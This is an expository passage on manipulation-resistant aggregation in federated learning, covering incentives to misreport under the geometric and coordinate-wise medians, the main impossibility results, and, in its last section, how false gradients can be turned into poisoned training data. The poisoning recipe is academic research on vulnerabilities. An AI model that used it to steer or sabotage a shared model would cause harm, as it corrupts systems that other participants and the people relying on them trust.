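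Lies lead to further lies here, but the process stops at a definite point, and the reports move further apart vertically instead of flattening. The clients could have reached the same result by reporting, at each step, the point they wanted the median to move to. Both reports would then have approached (1.73, 1), and their vertical disagreement would have disappeared. Because a report affects the median only through the direction of its pull, a client often has many equally good lies, and whether the data flatten can depend on which ones the clients choose.

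## How large the gain is when there are many clients

No α limits the gain from lying for every set of reports, but that result relies on an unusual case in which the reports form two distant groups of exactly equal size. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore also studied a large population whose reports are drawn from a fixed distribution. Their main theorem limits the gain by an amount that depends on the distribution's shape.

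Suppose the reports of the V other clients are independent draws from one distribution, which has at least five dimensions, a smooth density and a finite average distance from the origin. Let H be the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the average distance to a report, taken at the distribution's geometric median. For any positive ε and δ, there is then a number V₀ such that, with at least V₀ other clients, the strategic gain never exceeds

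1 + skew(H) + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here skew(H) is the skewness of H, which is zero when H stretches space equally in all directions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the geometric median asymptotically α-strategyproof, with α = skew(H).

The probability refers only to the draw of the other reports. For a typical draw, the limit holds for every target and every lie at once, so it covers even a client that has seen all the other reports. The other clients don't have to be honest, but their reports must behave like independent draws from a smooth distribution. This may fail if clients coordinate their lies, and real updates may not behave this way even without coordination. The theorem also doesn't give the size of V₀.

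### What the Hessian measures

In the picture of the ring and ropes, the other clients' pulls cancel at their median. If one client moves the ring from there by a small displacement v, the others pull back with a force of about V‖Hv‖, so H describes how firmly they hold the ring in place.

A report at distance r, in the direction of the unit vector u, contributes the matrix (I − uuᵀ)/r to this resistance, where I is the identity matrix. The report doesn't resist a small move along u, because its pull keeps the same strength and direction. It resists a small move perpendicular to u with a force of 1/r per unit of distance, because the direction of its pull changes. H is the average of these matrices over all reports.

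The skewness of H is

skew(H) = max ‖x‖‖Hx‖/(xᵀHx) − 1,

where the maximum runs over all non-zero vectors x. The fraction is one divided by the cosine of the angle between x and Hx, so the skewness depends on how far H can turn a vector.

### Why the limit holds

The proof has three steps. The first is to show that the client's achievable set is approximately an ellipsoid. The client can hold the ring at z only if the others' pull there is at most one unit, which near their median g means

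V‖H(z − g)‖ ≤ 1.

This set is an ellipsoid with a half-width of 1/(Vλ) in each principal direction of H, where λ is the eigenvalue in that direction and measures the other clients' resistance. The ellipsoid is therefore longest in the direction where that resistance is smallest.

If a client's target is outside the ellipsoid, honest reporting gives a point z on the edge. The client's pull there points along x = H(z − g), while the perpendicular to the edge points along Hx. As in the three-client example, the angle between these directions determines the gain for a nearby target, and the largest such angle gives a gain of 1 + skew(H).

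The second step goes from a smooth distribution to a finite number of reports. Each report makes a sharp point in the total distance, and the ellipsoid is a bad approximation close to these points. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore show that, in enough dimensions, very probably no report is near the median. In d dimensions, the closest of V reports is typically on the order of V^(−1/d) from the median, while the median of the V reports differs from the distribution's median by about V^(−1/2). With a million clients, both distances are about 0.001 in two dimensions, but in ten dimensions the closest report is about 0.25 away.

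A small move near a report at distance r changes that report's contribution to H by roughly the length of the move divided by r², so it isn't enough for the closest report to be further away than the median's random error. The proof needs V^(−1/2) to be much smaller than V^(−2/d), which requires more than four dimensions and is one reason the theorem starts at five.

The third step shows that the achievable set is convex, meaning that it has no dents. A convex set lies entirely on one side of the plane that touches it at the honest result, so the client can't get closer to its target than that plane. The angle between the honest pull and the perpendicular therefore limits the gain for distant targets as well as nearby ones. If part of the set extended past the plane, the client might do better.

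Convexity follows if the matrix H² plus a correction has no negative eigenvalues, where H is now the Hessian for the actual reports. The correction is the third derivative of the average distance multiplied by its gradient. Inside the achievable set, the gradient's length is at most 1/V, so the correction shrinks toward zero as the number of clients grows, while H² does not.

### Computing the skewness

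Let L be the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of H to the smallest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that

(1 + L)/(2√L) − 1 ≤ skew(H) ≤ L − 1,

and that the lower bound is exact in two dimensions. The two bounds can be far apart. For L = 4 they are 25% and 300%.

The lower bound is in fact exact in every dimension. The paper doesn't prove this, but it follows from a form of the Kantorovich inequality. Let m and M be the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Every eigenvalue λ lies between them, so (λ − m)(M − λ) is never negative, which rearranges to

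λ² + mM ≤ (m + M)λ.

Take any unit vector x and average this inequality over the eigenvalues, weighting each by the square of x's component in that direction. The result is

‖Hx‖² + mM ≤ (m + M)xᵀHx.

The left side is at least 2√(mM)‖Hx‖, because the sum of two squares is never less than twice the product of the numbers squared. Dividing then gives

‖Hx‖/(xᵀHx) ≤ (m + M)/(2√(mM)) = (1 + L)/(2√L).

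The largest gain is therefore about 6% when L is 2, 25% when L is 4 and 405% when L is 100. In the example with four groups at (±X, ±1), L is X², so the formula gives (1 + X²)/(2X), which matches the gain found there.

A server with access to the individual reports could estimate L from them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest using the reports in place of the unknown distribution, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover this. The calculation is manageable even for a model with a million parameters. With 1,000 clients, the server can obtain the eigenvalues from a 1,000-by-1,000 table comparing the directions of the reports, without writing out H. Secure aggregation would hide the individual reports required for this estimate.

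### When the ratio is large

El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain that L grows when reports are flattened along a few polarised directions, but they don't say how much polarisation it takes. The formula for H gives an estimate of that amount.

Suppose a report's distance from the median is independent of its direction. H is then proportional to I − P, where P is the average of uuᵀ over the reports. Each eigenvalue of P is the share of the total spread (the mean squared distance from the median) that lies in one direction, and the shares add up to 1. If one direction holds a share p and every other direction holds very little, the largest eigenvalue of H is proportional to about 1 and the smallest to 1 − p. Therefore

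L ≈ 1/(1 − p).

Two equal camps fit this description well if their members also differ slightly in many other ways, because all reports are then at about the same distance from the median. A bell curve does not fit it well, because many of its reports are near the middle of the polarised direction, so they are closer to the median and resist more strongly. Their ropes also point mostly in other directions, so they resist moves along the polarised direction, which the camps resist only weakly. The table compares the two, using a Gaussian distribution for the bell curve.

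| Share of spread in one direction | L, two equal camps | Largest gain | L, bell curve | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.6% | 1.16 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2 | 6% | 1.40 | 1.4% |
| 75% | 4 | 25% | 1.69 | 3.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 74% | 2.07 | 6.7% |
| 99% | 100 | 405% | 3.10 | 16% |

A client can therefore gain a lot by lying, in relative terms, only if one disagreement divides the clients into camps and is much larger than all the others combined. The camps also have to be nearly equal in size. If the split in the 90% row changes from 50–50 to 60–40, the median moves about 70% of the way from the midpoint to the larger camp, whose members now surround it and make it harder to move. L falls from 10 to about 2, and the largest gain falls from 74% to 6%.

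These are limits on a ratio, and as before the distance itself may be tiny. The ellipsoid gives a limit on that too. Let x be the unit vector from the honest result to the client's target. The honest result is a distance xᵀH⁻¹x/V from the median, measured along x, and no achievable point is further along x than ‖H⁻¹x‖/V. A lie can't save the client more than the difference. The difference is largest when x combines the two extreme directions of H, which gives a maximum saving of

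(L − 1)²/(4(L + 1)) × r/V,

where r is the typical distance of a report from the median.

With 1,000 other clients, this is 0.008% of r if L is 2, 0.18% if L is 10 and 2.4% if L is 100. When reports differ in many directions, an ordinary client's own target is also about r from the median, so its relative gain is about as small as these percentages, even if the theorem's upper bound is 74% or 405%.

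### A simulation

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also simulated 500,000 reports drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution with variance c in one direction and 1/c in the other, so that the cloud of reports is c times as wide as it is high. They then added 5,000 strategic clients, about 1% of the total, who all had the same target.

To find a target for which the bloc would gain by lying, they worked out how far it could move the median in each direction and combined the two extremes into one point. This point lies just outside a corner of the set of medians the bloc can achieve. They then tried a grid of false reports near the target and kept the best one. Searching near the target is enough because the bloc can make any achievable point the median by reporting it.

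The gain increased with c. The plot covers c up to about 40, and its vertical axis is marked up to 15%. The ellipse approximation agrees with this range. For c = 40, it gives L ≈ 4.1 and a gain of about 18% for the corner target, while the worst possible target would allow 26%.

This gain is modest for a cloud 40 times as wide as it is high, because L grows only logarithmically as the cloud gets more elongated. For an elongated Gaussian in the plane that is c times as wide as it is high, L is about ln(4c) − 1. To reach L = 100, c would have to be about 10⁴³.

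The simulation doesn't test the theorem directly, because it has two dimensions instead of five or more and a bloc instead of a single client. The bloc pulls with 5,000 units of force, so its achievable set is about 5,000 times as wide as one client's. The greater width makes the effect large enough to measure but has little influence on the ratio. Even so, for c = 40 the ellipse approximation suggests that lying brings the median only about 0.002 units closer to the point the whole bloc wants. For comparison, the reports have a standard deviation of 6.3 in the wide direction and 0.16 in the narrow one.

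El-Mhamdi and colleagues are cautious about experiments of this kind. A search that finds no profitable lie may have missed one.

### Clients who care more about some directions

So far we have assumed that each client cares equally about every direction. But a hospital for elderly patients may care mostly about the parameters that affect predictions for that age group.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe such preferences by a matrix S. The client minimises ‖S(z − t)‖, where z is the result and t its target, so an error matters more in the directions that S stretches. If all coordinates are stretched by S, the client's dissatisfaction becomes ordinary distance again, and the earlier argument applies to the stretched ellipsoid. The limit on the gain changes from 1 + skew(H) to

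1 + skew(S⁻¹HS⁻¹).

Suppose H has eigenvalues 1 and 4, with the smaller one in the polarised direction. A client that cares equally about both directions can gain up to 25% by lying. If it cares twice as much about the polarised direction, the ratio of eigenvalues rises from 4 to 16 and the limit rises to 113%. If it cares twice as much about the other direction, the ratio falls to 1 and the gain disappears as the number of clients grows.

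An honest report divides a client's influence between directions according to how far away its target is in each, regardless of how much the client cares about each. The second client would prefer to put more of its influence on the polarised question, because that is where it can move the result furthest and where it cares most about the result. The third client has no reason to do this, because it cares more about the other direction, by exactly enough to offset the greater resistance there.

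### Weakening the pull in polarised directions

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose trying to reduce the incentive to lie with the skewed geometric median, which changes how much force clients have in each direction. The server multiplies every report by a matrix Σ, computes the geometric median, and multiplies the result by Σ⁻¹. If Σ halves the horizontal coordinate, a client that pulls horizontally has half a unit of force, while one that pulls vertically still has a full unit. The votes remain equal in the sense that every client is subject to the same rule.

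For a client with preferences S, the limit on the gain becomes 1 + skew(S⁻¹H_ΣS⁻¹), where H_Σ is the Hessian of the average distance after skewing, expressed in the original coordinates. El-Mhamdi and colleagues only sketch the proof.

According to the theorem as printed, a client also gains nothing by lying in the limit if H_Σ = S^(1/2). This appears to be an error, because S⁻¹S^(1/2)S⁻¹ is S^(−3/2), which still has positive skewness unless S stretches all directions equally. The correct condition is that H_Σ is proportional to S². The paper's appendix derives this condition, and its worked example uses it.

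An example shows how skewing can help. A quarter of the clients report each of the points (8, 0), (−8, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and one more client cares equally about both directions. Each report on the horizontal axis resists only vertical moves, with a force of 1/8 per unit moved, while each report on the vertical axis resists only horizontal moves, with a force of 1 per unit. L is therefore 8, and the largest gain is 59%.

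If the server halves all horizontal coordinates, the reports on the horizontal axis move to (±4, 0), so they resist vertical moves with a force of 1/4. For the reports on the vertical axis, a horizontal move that was one unit long is now half a unit long, and their horizontal force also counts for half, so their resistance falls from 1 to 1/4. The two resistances are now equal, so L is 1 and the incentive to lie vanishes in the limit.

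El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest a formula for the skewing matrix, Σ = H^(−1/2), and state that it works when every report lies along one of the principal directions of Σ, as they do in this example. They show that skewing preserves the directions of the pulls, but it also changes the distances, on which the Hessian depends. Here the formula shrinks the horizontal coordinate too much, by a factor of 2.8 relative to the vertical one, so the largest gain falls from 59% to 14% rather than to zero.

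Skewing does not reduce the largest gain for the four groups at (±X, ±1), which stays at 50 times for X = 100 whatever matrix the server chooses. In a plane, each report resists only moves at right angles to the line between it and the median. Skewing changes how strongly a report resists, but not the direction in the original coordinates. Each of these four reports resists vertical moves X² times as strongly as horizontal ones, so no reweighting of the four can bring L below X².

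In the first example, each client disagrees with the centre on only one question, so the server can strengthen one set of clients relative to the other. In the second, every client takes a side on both questions.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues left open whether a suitable matrix always exists, whether it is unique up to scale, and how to compute it. The four-group example suggests that one doesn't always exist, but it doesn't formally settle the question for smooth distributions, because its reports sit at exact points. Even when a suitable matrix exists, it is hard to find, because skewing usually moves the median, and the Hessian must have the right shape at the new median.

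El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no skewed geometric median can remove the incentive to lie for two clients whose preference matrices aren't proportional to each other, because H_Σ can't be proportional to both. Suppose one client cares twice as much about the first direction and another twice as much about the second. If the server could choose H_Σ freely, it could eliminate the first client's gain, but the second could then gain up to 113%. Making H_Σ equal in all directions would limit each client's gain to 25%. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also leave open which matrix is the best compromise for a whole population. To find it, a server would have to learn what each client cares about, and clients could misreport that too.

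Even the right matrix would remove the incentive only in the limit of many clients. Jia considers strategyproof rules that treat clients alike, return any vector that everyone reports, shift with the reports when all of them shift by the same amount, and limit one client's influence. Every such rule uses a fixed set of perpendicular axes and picks the report of a fixed rank, such as the middle one, along each axis. With three or more clients, a skewed geometric median meets the other four conditions, but in two or more dimensions it doesn't work axis by axis, so it can't be strategyproof. For any finite number of clients above two, there is therefore some set of reports where a client can gain by misreporting.

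## Rules that never reward misreporting, and what they cost

Unlike the skewed geometric median, the coordinate-wise median removes the incentive to lie for any number of clients, because its achievable sets are boxes.

### Why separate medians remove the incentive

Suppose every client but one has reported. In each coordinate, the last client is in the same position as the moderation group that wanted a threshold of 50. If the total number of clients is odd, it can achieve only the interval between the others' two middle values, and the median is the point of that interval nearest to its report. (If the number of clients is even, the server has to decide in advance whether to take the lower or the upper middle value. The interval then has different ends, but the argument is the same.)

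The coordinates don't affect one another, so the client can achieve all the points in the box whose sides are these intervals, and only those points. As Jia explains, the rule returns the point in the box nearest to the client's report. Squared distance is the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate, and the rule makes each difference as small as the box allows. An honest client therefore gets the point in the box nearest to its target, and no misreport can bring any coordinate closer.

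The three clients from the earlier example want (0, 0), (0, 2) and a point far to the right, say (1000, 0). If all three report honestly, the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0). The client that wants (0, 2) gained by reporting (0, 3) under the geometric median. Under the coordinate-wise median, its achievable set is the horizontal segment from (0, 0) to (1000, 0), because both other clients report 0 in the second coordinate. The point of that segment nearest to (0, 2) is (0, 0), which the client already gets by reporting honestly.

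This client would still prefer the geometric median. It is now 2 units from the result, compared with 1.15 under the geometric median if it was honest and 1 if it lied. A strategyproof rule ensures that clients can't improve the result for themselves by lying, but it doesn't bring the result closer to what they want. The total distance hardly changes in this example, rising from 1,001.7 to 1,002.

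The argument also works for a client that cares more about some coordinates than others, since it still wants each coordinate as close to its target as possible. It fails for a client that cares about combinations of coordinates. Suppose a client's box is the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1), its target is (2, 0), and it only wants the two coordinates to add up to 2. An honest report gives (1, 0), which adds up to 1. If the client reports (2, 1), it gets (1, 1), which adds up to 2. A neural network's predictions depend on many parameters in combination, so clients that care about predictions may well have such preferences.

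### How researchers ruled out the alternatives

Moulin showed in 1980 that, when clients report single numbers, every efficient strategyproof rule that treats all clients alike takes the median of the clients' reports and some fixed fictitious reports, called phantoms. A result is efficient if no other result would be better for some client without being worse for another.

The rules that Kim and Roush found for the plane in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* do the same along each of two fixed axes. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, list how the number of phantoms depends on what else the server requires. For an odd number n of clients:

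- If the rule only has to be continuous, it uses n + 1 phantoms. They can outvote all the clients together, so a rule that always returns the same vector qualifies.
- If the rule has to return any vector that all clients report, it uses n − 1 phantoms. Some of these can be infinite. With all of them at minus infinity, the rule returns the smallest real report.
- If the rule has to be efficient, it uses no phantoms. It is then the coordinate-wise median, and the server can only choose the axes.

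Most earlier results for more than two dimensions assumed that two clients with the same target may weight the coordinates differently, which makes the axes part of the problem. If all clients instead measure their dissatisfaction by straight-line distance, which favours no direction, a rule might be able to avoid axes altogether.

Jia's theorem of September 2026, which ruled out the skewed geometric median, shows that this can't happen for an important class of rules, whatever the number of dimensions. It covers three or more clients and strategyproof rules that meet four conditions:

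- *Anonymity.* The result depends on the reports but not on who sent them. Without this condition, the server could always return the report of one favoured client.
- *Unanimity.* If all clients report the same vector, the rule returns it. Without this condition, the server could ignore the reports.
- *Translation equivariance.* If every report shifts by the same vector, so does the result. This excludes finite phantoms. In Jia's example, the rule takes the median of five reports and two zeros. It returns 2 for the reports 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If every report falls by 3, it returns 0 instead of −1.
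- *Bounded individual influence.* While the other reports stay fixed, one client can't move the result arbitrarily far. This excludes the rule that returns the smallest report.

Every such rule picks the value at a fixed rank along each of a fixed set of perpendicular axes, and never the smallest or largest value. With 101 clients, for example, it might pick the 40th smallest value along one axis and the 51st smallest along another. Jia doesn't need to assume that the rule is continuous, because unanimity and strategyproofness together imply continuity.

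The proof removes clients two at a time. Jia fixes the reports of all but two clients and shows that exactly one point is the result whenever either of the two reports it, whatever the other reports. For the ordinary median of five numbers, this point is the median of the other three. Mapping the other n − 2 clients' reports to this point gives a strategyproof rule for those clients, and Jia proves that the rule's achievable sets are boxes that all share the same axes. Repeating the step reduces the problem to rules for one or two clients, which are easy to classify. Adding each pair of clients back then raises the rank along every axis by one, just as the median is the second of three values but the third of five.

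Of the four conditions, translation equivariance is the most debatable in federated learning. An update of zero means "leave the model as it is", so a server designed to be cautious might reasonably add phantoms at zero. Kim and Roush's result covers such rules in the plane, but Jia leaves open how to classify them in higher dimensions.

### No such rule treats all directions alike

One can infer from Jia's theorem that symmetry and strategyproofness conflict. The tilted triangle that ruled out the geometric median also shows that no other rule can both meet the four conditions and rotate with the reports. For more than three clients, the argument uses a regular polygon with one corner for each client. Turning the polygon by one corner leaves the set of reports unchanged, so a rule with both properties must return the centre. After a suitable tilt, the centre shares no coordinate with any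 corner. The same argument works in higher dimensions.

The server also cannot choose axes based on the reports, for example by aligning them with the directions in which the reports vary most, because some client could sometimes gain by misreporting to tilt the axes. It can, however, use prior knowledge to choose them. *Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Barak, 2026) cites a finding that, for certain distributions of targets, turning the axes by 45 degrees in advance improves the result.

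### The price in total distance

When clients are honest, the geometric median has the lowest possible social cost by definition. Another rule's approximation ratio is the worst-case ratio of its social cost to this minimum, so it measures how much the server can lose by switching to that rule.

In Barak's example of the loss, k clients report (1, 0), another k report (0, 1), and one reports (0, 0), where k is large. The last client's report gives 0 a majority in each coordinate, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0) and the total distance is 2k. At (½, ½), the total would be about 1.41k. The ratio of the two totals approaches √2, and no set of reports in the plane gives a larger ratio.

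Small federations lose less. Goel and Hann-Caruthers proved that the ratio in the plane for an odd number n of clients is exactly

√2 · √(n² + 1)/(n + 1),

which is 1.12 for three clients, 1.20 for five and 1.40 for 101. The worst case for three clients is (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), with a total distance of 5, while the geometric median is (0, 1), with a total of 4.47.

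With d coordinates, a simple argument bounds the ratio by √d. The coordinate-wise median minimises total distance when distance is measured as the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. This measure is at least the straight-line distance and at most √d times as large, so the median's total straight-line distance is at most √d times the minimum. For the digit-recognition network with 1,663,370 parameters, this bound is about 1,290, which would make the coordinate-wise median's accuracy guarantee useless.

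Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ*, proved that the true ratio is at most √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.547, for any number of coordinates d. They report that researchers had generally believed it grows like √d.

A weaker limit of 3 has a short proof. We can place the coordinate-wise median at zero and choose the unit of length so that the geometric median is a vector z of length 1. In each coordinate, at least half of the reports are at zero or on the opposite side of zero from z, so they differ from z by at least the size of z's coordinate. For each report, the squares of z's coordinates where this happens add up to between 0 and 1, and the average of these sums is at least ½. The report's distance from z is at least the square root of its sum, which is at least the sum itself, so the mean distance from the reports to z is at least ½. Moving from z to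 zero adds at most 1 to each distance, which at most triples the mean.

Gravin and Jia obtain the sharper bound by finding the worst arrangement of reports. They also give examples whose ratios approach 1.547 as the number of coordinates grows, so the bound is essentially exact for large models.

### Why no other rule does better

Jia proved that no anonymous strategyproof rule has a lower ratio than the coordinate-wise median for three or more clients in any number of dimensions. Goel and Hann-Caruthers had already shown this for odd numbers of clients in two dimensions.

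If all clients report the same vector, a rule with a finite ratio must return it, because the lowest possible social cost is zero. Jia then removes the effect of any phantoms by shifting all the reports by a very large vector, applying the rule and shifting the result back, which doesn't raise the ratio. In the example with two phantom zeros, a large upward shift makes the rule return the second smallest of the five reports.

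A rule with a lower ratio than the median would also have to limit each client's influence, so by the theorem its shifted version picks the value at a fixed rank on each axis. Counting ranks from the other end on some axes gives mirror images of this shifted rule, all with the same ratio. Their outputs are the corners of a box that contains the coordinate-wise median. The total distance to the reports is largest at a corner of the box, so the median always does at least as well as one of the mirror images.

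The server can improve the ratio slightly by treating clients unequally. With four clients and at least three dimensions, the coordinate-wise median has a ratio of at least 1.49. If the server counts one client's report twice when it takes the medians, the ratio falls to 1.41. Jia proved that, for any fixed number of dimensions, such advantages disappear as the number of clients grows.

### Results that every client dislikes

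A ratio of 1.547 limits the total loss, but in three or more dimensions the coordinate-wise median can leave every client worse off than the geometric median would. In the earlier example with reports at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median lies outside the convex hull of the reports. It is 1 unit from each client, while the geometric median is 0.82 units from each.

Another strategyproof rule wouldn't avoid this problem. Kim and Roush found that no continuous, anonymous and strategyproof rule is efficient in three or more dimensions. In two dimensions, the coordinate-wise median of an odd number of reports is always efficient.

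### Choosing the axes at random

Researchers had long suspected that a server could do better by choosing the axes at random, and Barak proved it in May 2026. The server rotates all the reports by a random angle, takes the coordinate-wise median and rotates the result back. The clients can't influence the angle, so lying doesn't help them even if they know the angle in advance.

In the plane, the expected ratio is exactly 4/π, or about 1.27, instead of 1.41. Adding the distances along each axis overstates the straight-line distance by a factor of up to √2, depending on its direction, but the factor averages 4/π over all directions.

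The server could also compute the result for every angle and return the average, known as the projection median. This rule is deterministic, and its total distance is no higher than the expected total with random axes. But it treats all directions alike, and Barak confirms that it isn't strategyproof.

Random axes help much less when the model is large. Barak shows that with many coordinates the expected ratio lies between about 1.41 and 1.547, so the improvement is at most about 9%. A rotation matrix for the digit-recognition network would also have about 2.8 trillion entries.

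Chan, Lin and Wang (2026) found the 4/π ratio independently in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under Lₚ-norm Social Cost*. They also showed that random axes no longer lower the worst-case ratio if the server judges a result by the square root of the summed squared distances. A different randomised rule returns the average of the reports half the time and a randomly chosen client's report otherwise. Its ratio by that measure is at most 1.21, compared with 1.41 for the coordinate-wise median.

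That rule deters lying only on average. If one of n clients exaggerates by a distance δ, the average moves by δ/n. The server returns the average half the time, so the client's expected gain is at most δ/(2n). With probability 1/(2n), the server instead returns the client's own report, which misses the client's target by δ. The expected loss is therefore exactly δ/(2n), so exaggerating can't help the client on average. The rule doesn't protect against sabotage, because a Byzantine client has no target to miss and can ruin the model whenever the server returns the average.

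Nobody has found the best randomised strategyproof rule. Song (2026), in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median*, determines how well the coordinate-wise median performs with randomly rotated axes, for objectives between the total distance and the root of the summed squared distances, but stresses that other rules might do better. *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms* (2026) describes the best approximation ratio in higher dimensions as an open problem.

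### Clients that lie together

Strategyproofness protects against clients that lie alone, but under the coordinate-wise median, two clients can both gain by lying together. Suppose five clients want (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0), (5, 5) and (−5, −5). Honest reports give (0, 0), which is 1 unit from the targets of the first two clients. If both of them report (½, ½), the median moves to that point, only 0.71 units from each of their targets. Each accepts a worse value on the coordinate that already matched its target in exchange for the other's help in improving the other coordinate.

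Such deals require members with different targets. If all members of a group want the same vector, no joint lie can help them under any strategyproof rule. If they switch from the joint lie to honest reports one at a time, each switch leaves the result at least as close to their shared target. The 5,000 strategic clients in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' simulation, who all had the same target, therefore could not have gained by lying under the coordinate-wise median. A strategic client that creates many fake clients would also gain nothing by submitting false vectors through them.

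Ruling out vote trading severely limits the choice of rules. Tang, Yu and Zhao (2020), in *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space*, call a rule group-strategyproof if no group can lie to make all its members strictly better off. They proved that in two or more dimensions every deterministic, unanimous and group-strategyproof rule is dictatorial, meaning it always returns the same client's report. Bordes, Laffond and Le Breton had earlier proved this for Euclidean distance.

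A dictatorial rule can make the total distance n − 1 times the minimum, which is 29 times for the federation of 30 health facilities. The other clients' data also no longer affect the model, which defeats the purpose of the federation. Randomness helps only a little. Tang and colleagues proved that if a randomised rule is unanimous, group-strategyproof and shifts with the reports, its result always lies on the line segment between the reports of two fixed clients.

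### What the server has to trade

The table compares four deterministic rules for an odd number n of clients in two or more dimensions. It shows the worst-case total distance as a multiple of the minimum.

| Rule | Breakdown point | Strategyproof | Total distance | Treats clients alike | Treats directions alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/n | No | 2 − 2/n | Yes | Yes |
| One fixed client's report | 1/n | Yes | n − 1 | No | Yes |
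| Geometric median | About one half | No | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinate-wise median | About one half | Yes | At most 1.547 | Yes | No |

The two medians have the same breakdown point, so a server that switches from the geometric to the coordinate-wise median doesn't need a larger honest majority. But it gives up the lowest total distance to the clients' updates, equal treatment of all directions and, in three or more dimensions, the guarantee that no other result would be better for every client.

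Among the rules that Jia's theorem allows, taking the middle value is best for both robustness and accuracy. If a rule takes the kth smallest of n values, k corrupted reports can lower the result without limit, and n + 1 − k can raise it without limit. The smaller of these two numbers is largest when k is the middle rank, which also gives the lowest approximation ratio.

How much accuracy the server loses depends on how error is measured. Total distance is the natural measure if the targets are opinions about content moderation. In ordinary training, the goal is the average of the honest gradients, which minimises the total squared distance. By that measure, the two medians have the same worst case. Neither is farther from the average than the square root of the total variance, so each can raise the total squared distance to at most double its minimum. Both come arbitrarily close to that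 bound when the reports split almost evenly between two points.

The geometric median can still be more accurate than the coordinate-wise median in ordinary conditions. Suppose many honest reports differ only by independent, bell-shaped noise of the same size in every coordinate. The coordinate-wise median's mean squared error is then about 57% larger than the average's for any number of coordinates. The geometric median's error is about 27% larger than the average's with two coordinates and 5% larger with ten, and the difference approaches zero as the number of coordinates grows.

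## From reported vectors to poisoned training data

The results on incentives assume that each client has a target vector, can report any vector it likes, and cares only about the distance from the aggregate to its target. Real clients train models on data, and some control only that data. For example, a phone's owner may be unable to alter its training code, or a platform may collect a person's likes and posts and train on them centrally.

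### Steering a model with data alone

In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain conditions, a client that could bring the model to a target by sending false gradients can also bring the model arbitrarily close to that target by using a false dataset.

Their setting is personalised federated learning. The server learns a shared model ρ, and each client n also has a personal model θₙ. Training minimises the sum over all clients of

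(loss of θₙ on client n's data) + R(ρ, θₙ),

where R is a penalty for the difference between the personal model and the shared one. A client with little data gets a personal model close to ρ, while a client with a lot of data mostly follows its own. In each round, the client sends the gradient of R, which is the pull of its personal model on ρ.

The penalty R determines the aggregation rule. For given personal models θₙ, the best shared model ρ is their average if R is λ‖ρ − θₙ‖² and their geometric median if R is λ‖ρ − θₙ‖. In the second case, every client pulls on the shared model with the same force λ.

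The theorem also requires a learning guarantee, which Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC* learning. Suppose a client uses its preferred model to label randomly chosen inputs, perhaps with some noise. With enough of this data, the client's personal model must, with high probability, get as close as desired to the preferred one, whatever fixed datasets the other clients supply. Without this guarantee, an honest client might never get the model it wants, however much data it contributed. They proved that linear and logistic regression have this property if the inputs vary in every direction and each client's loss is a sum over its data points, so that more data gives the loss more weight relative to the penalty.

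The same guarantee helps a dishonest client. A gradient attack becomes a dataset in three steps:

1. Take a gradient attack that settles down, so that the false gradient approaches a fixed vector and the shared model comes to rest at the target.
2. Find a personal model that would produce this gradient if the client followed the protocol.
3. Label enough inputs with that personal model. By the learning guarantee, training gives the client approximately this model, and the shared model comes to rest near the target.

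For example, suppose the penalty is squared and ten honest clients have so much data that their personal models hardly move. If those models sum to zero, an eleventh client that wants the shared model at t labels its data with the model 11t. This is the usual attack on the average, except that the client changes its labels instead of the vector it reports. The proof assumes convex losses, for which any point with zero gradient is a minimum.

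Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, with ten honest clients holding 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the shared model to classify each digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. Both false gradients and a false dataset of just 2,000 points achieved this with the squared penalty. Some of the false inputs had pixel values that no real image can have, and an equally effective attack with valid values took far more data. The gradient attack failed with the unsquared penalty.

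A client can still gain by misreporting, even though the attacker couldn't take over the geometric median. In the earlier three-client example, the client that wants (0, 2) gained by reporting (0, 3). If all three clients have plenty of data and a convex loss, that client can get the same result by labelling its data with the model (0, 3). The server would find no errors in its computations, and where there are no agreed correct labels, as in content moderation, the client can claim that its labels are sincere.

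Lying with data has drawbacks for the client. Its personal model also learns the false labels, so a hospital that wants good predictions for its patients would have to train another model separately. The client must also know how the other clients will pull on the shared model at the point it is targeting. In a federation, it can infer their total pull from how the shared model moves between rounds, but a person whose data goes to a central server usually doesn't see the rounds.

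The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2024) showed that poisoned data can imitate gradient attacks on neural networks in a worst-case scenario. Poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced a network's accuracy to that of random guessing. Sabotaging a network in this way is easier than bringing its millions of parameters close to a chosen target.

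A saboteur still gains an advantage from controlling the vector. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between a model's error on its training data and on new data. They proved that if at least a third of the clients are malicious, false vectors can widen this gap more than any false dataset can, and the difference grows as the malicious share approaches one half. A client that chooses its vectors can watch the training and respond to a single changed training example, whereas a poisoned dataset is fixed in advance. In simulations with 15 clients, the difference also appeared with fewer attackers. The difference matters less for a strategic client, which wants the model to converge to one point.

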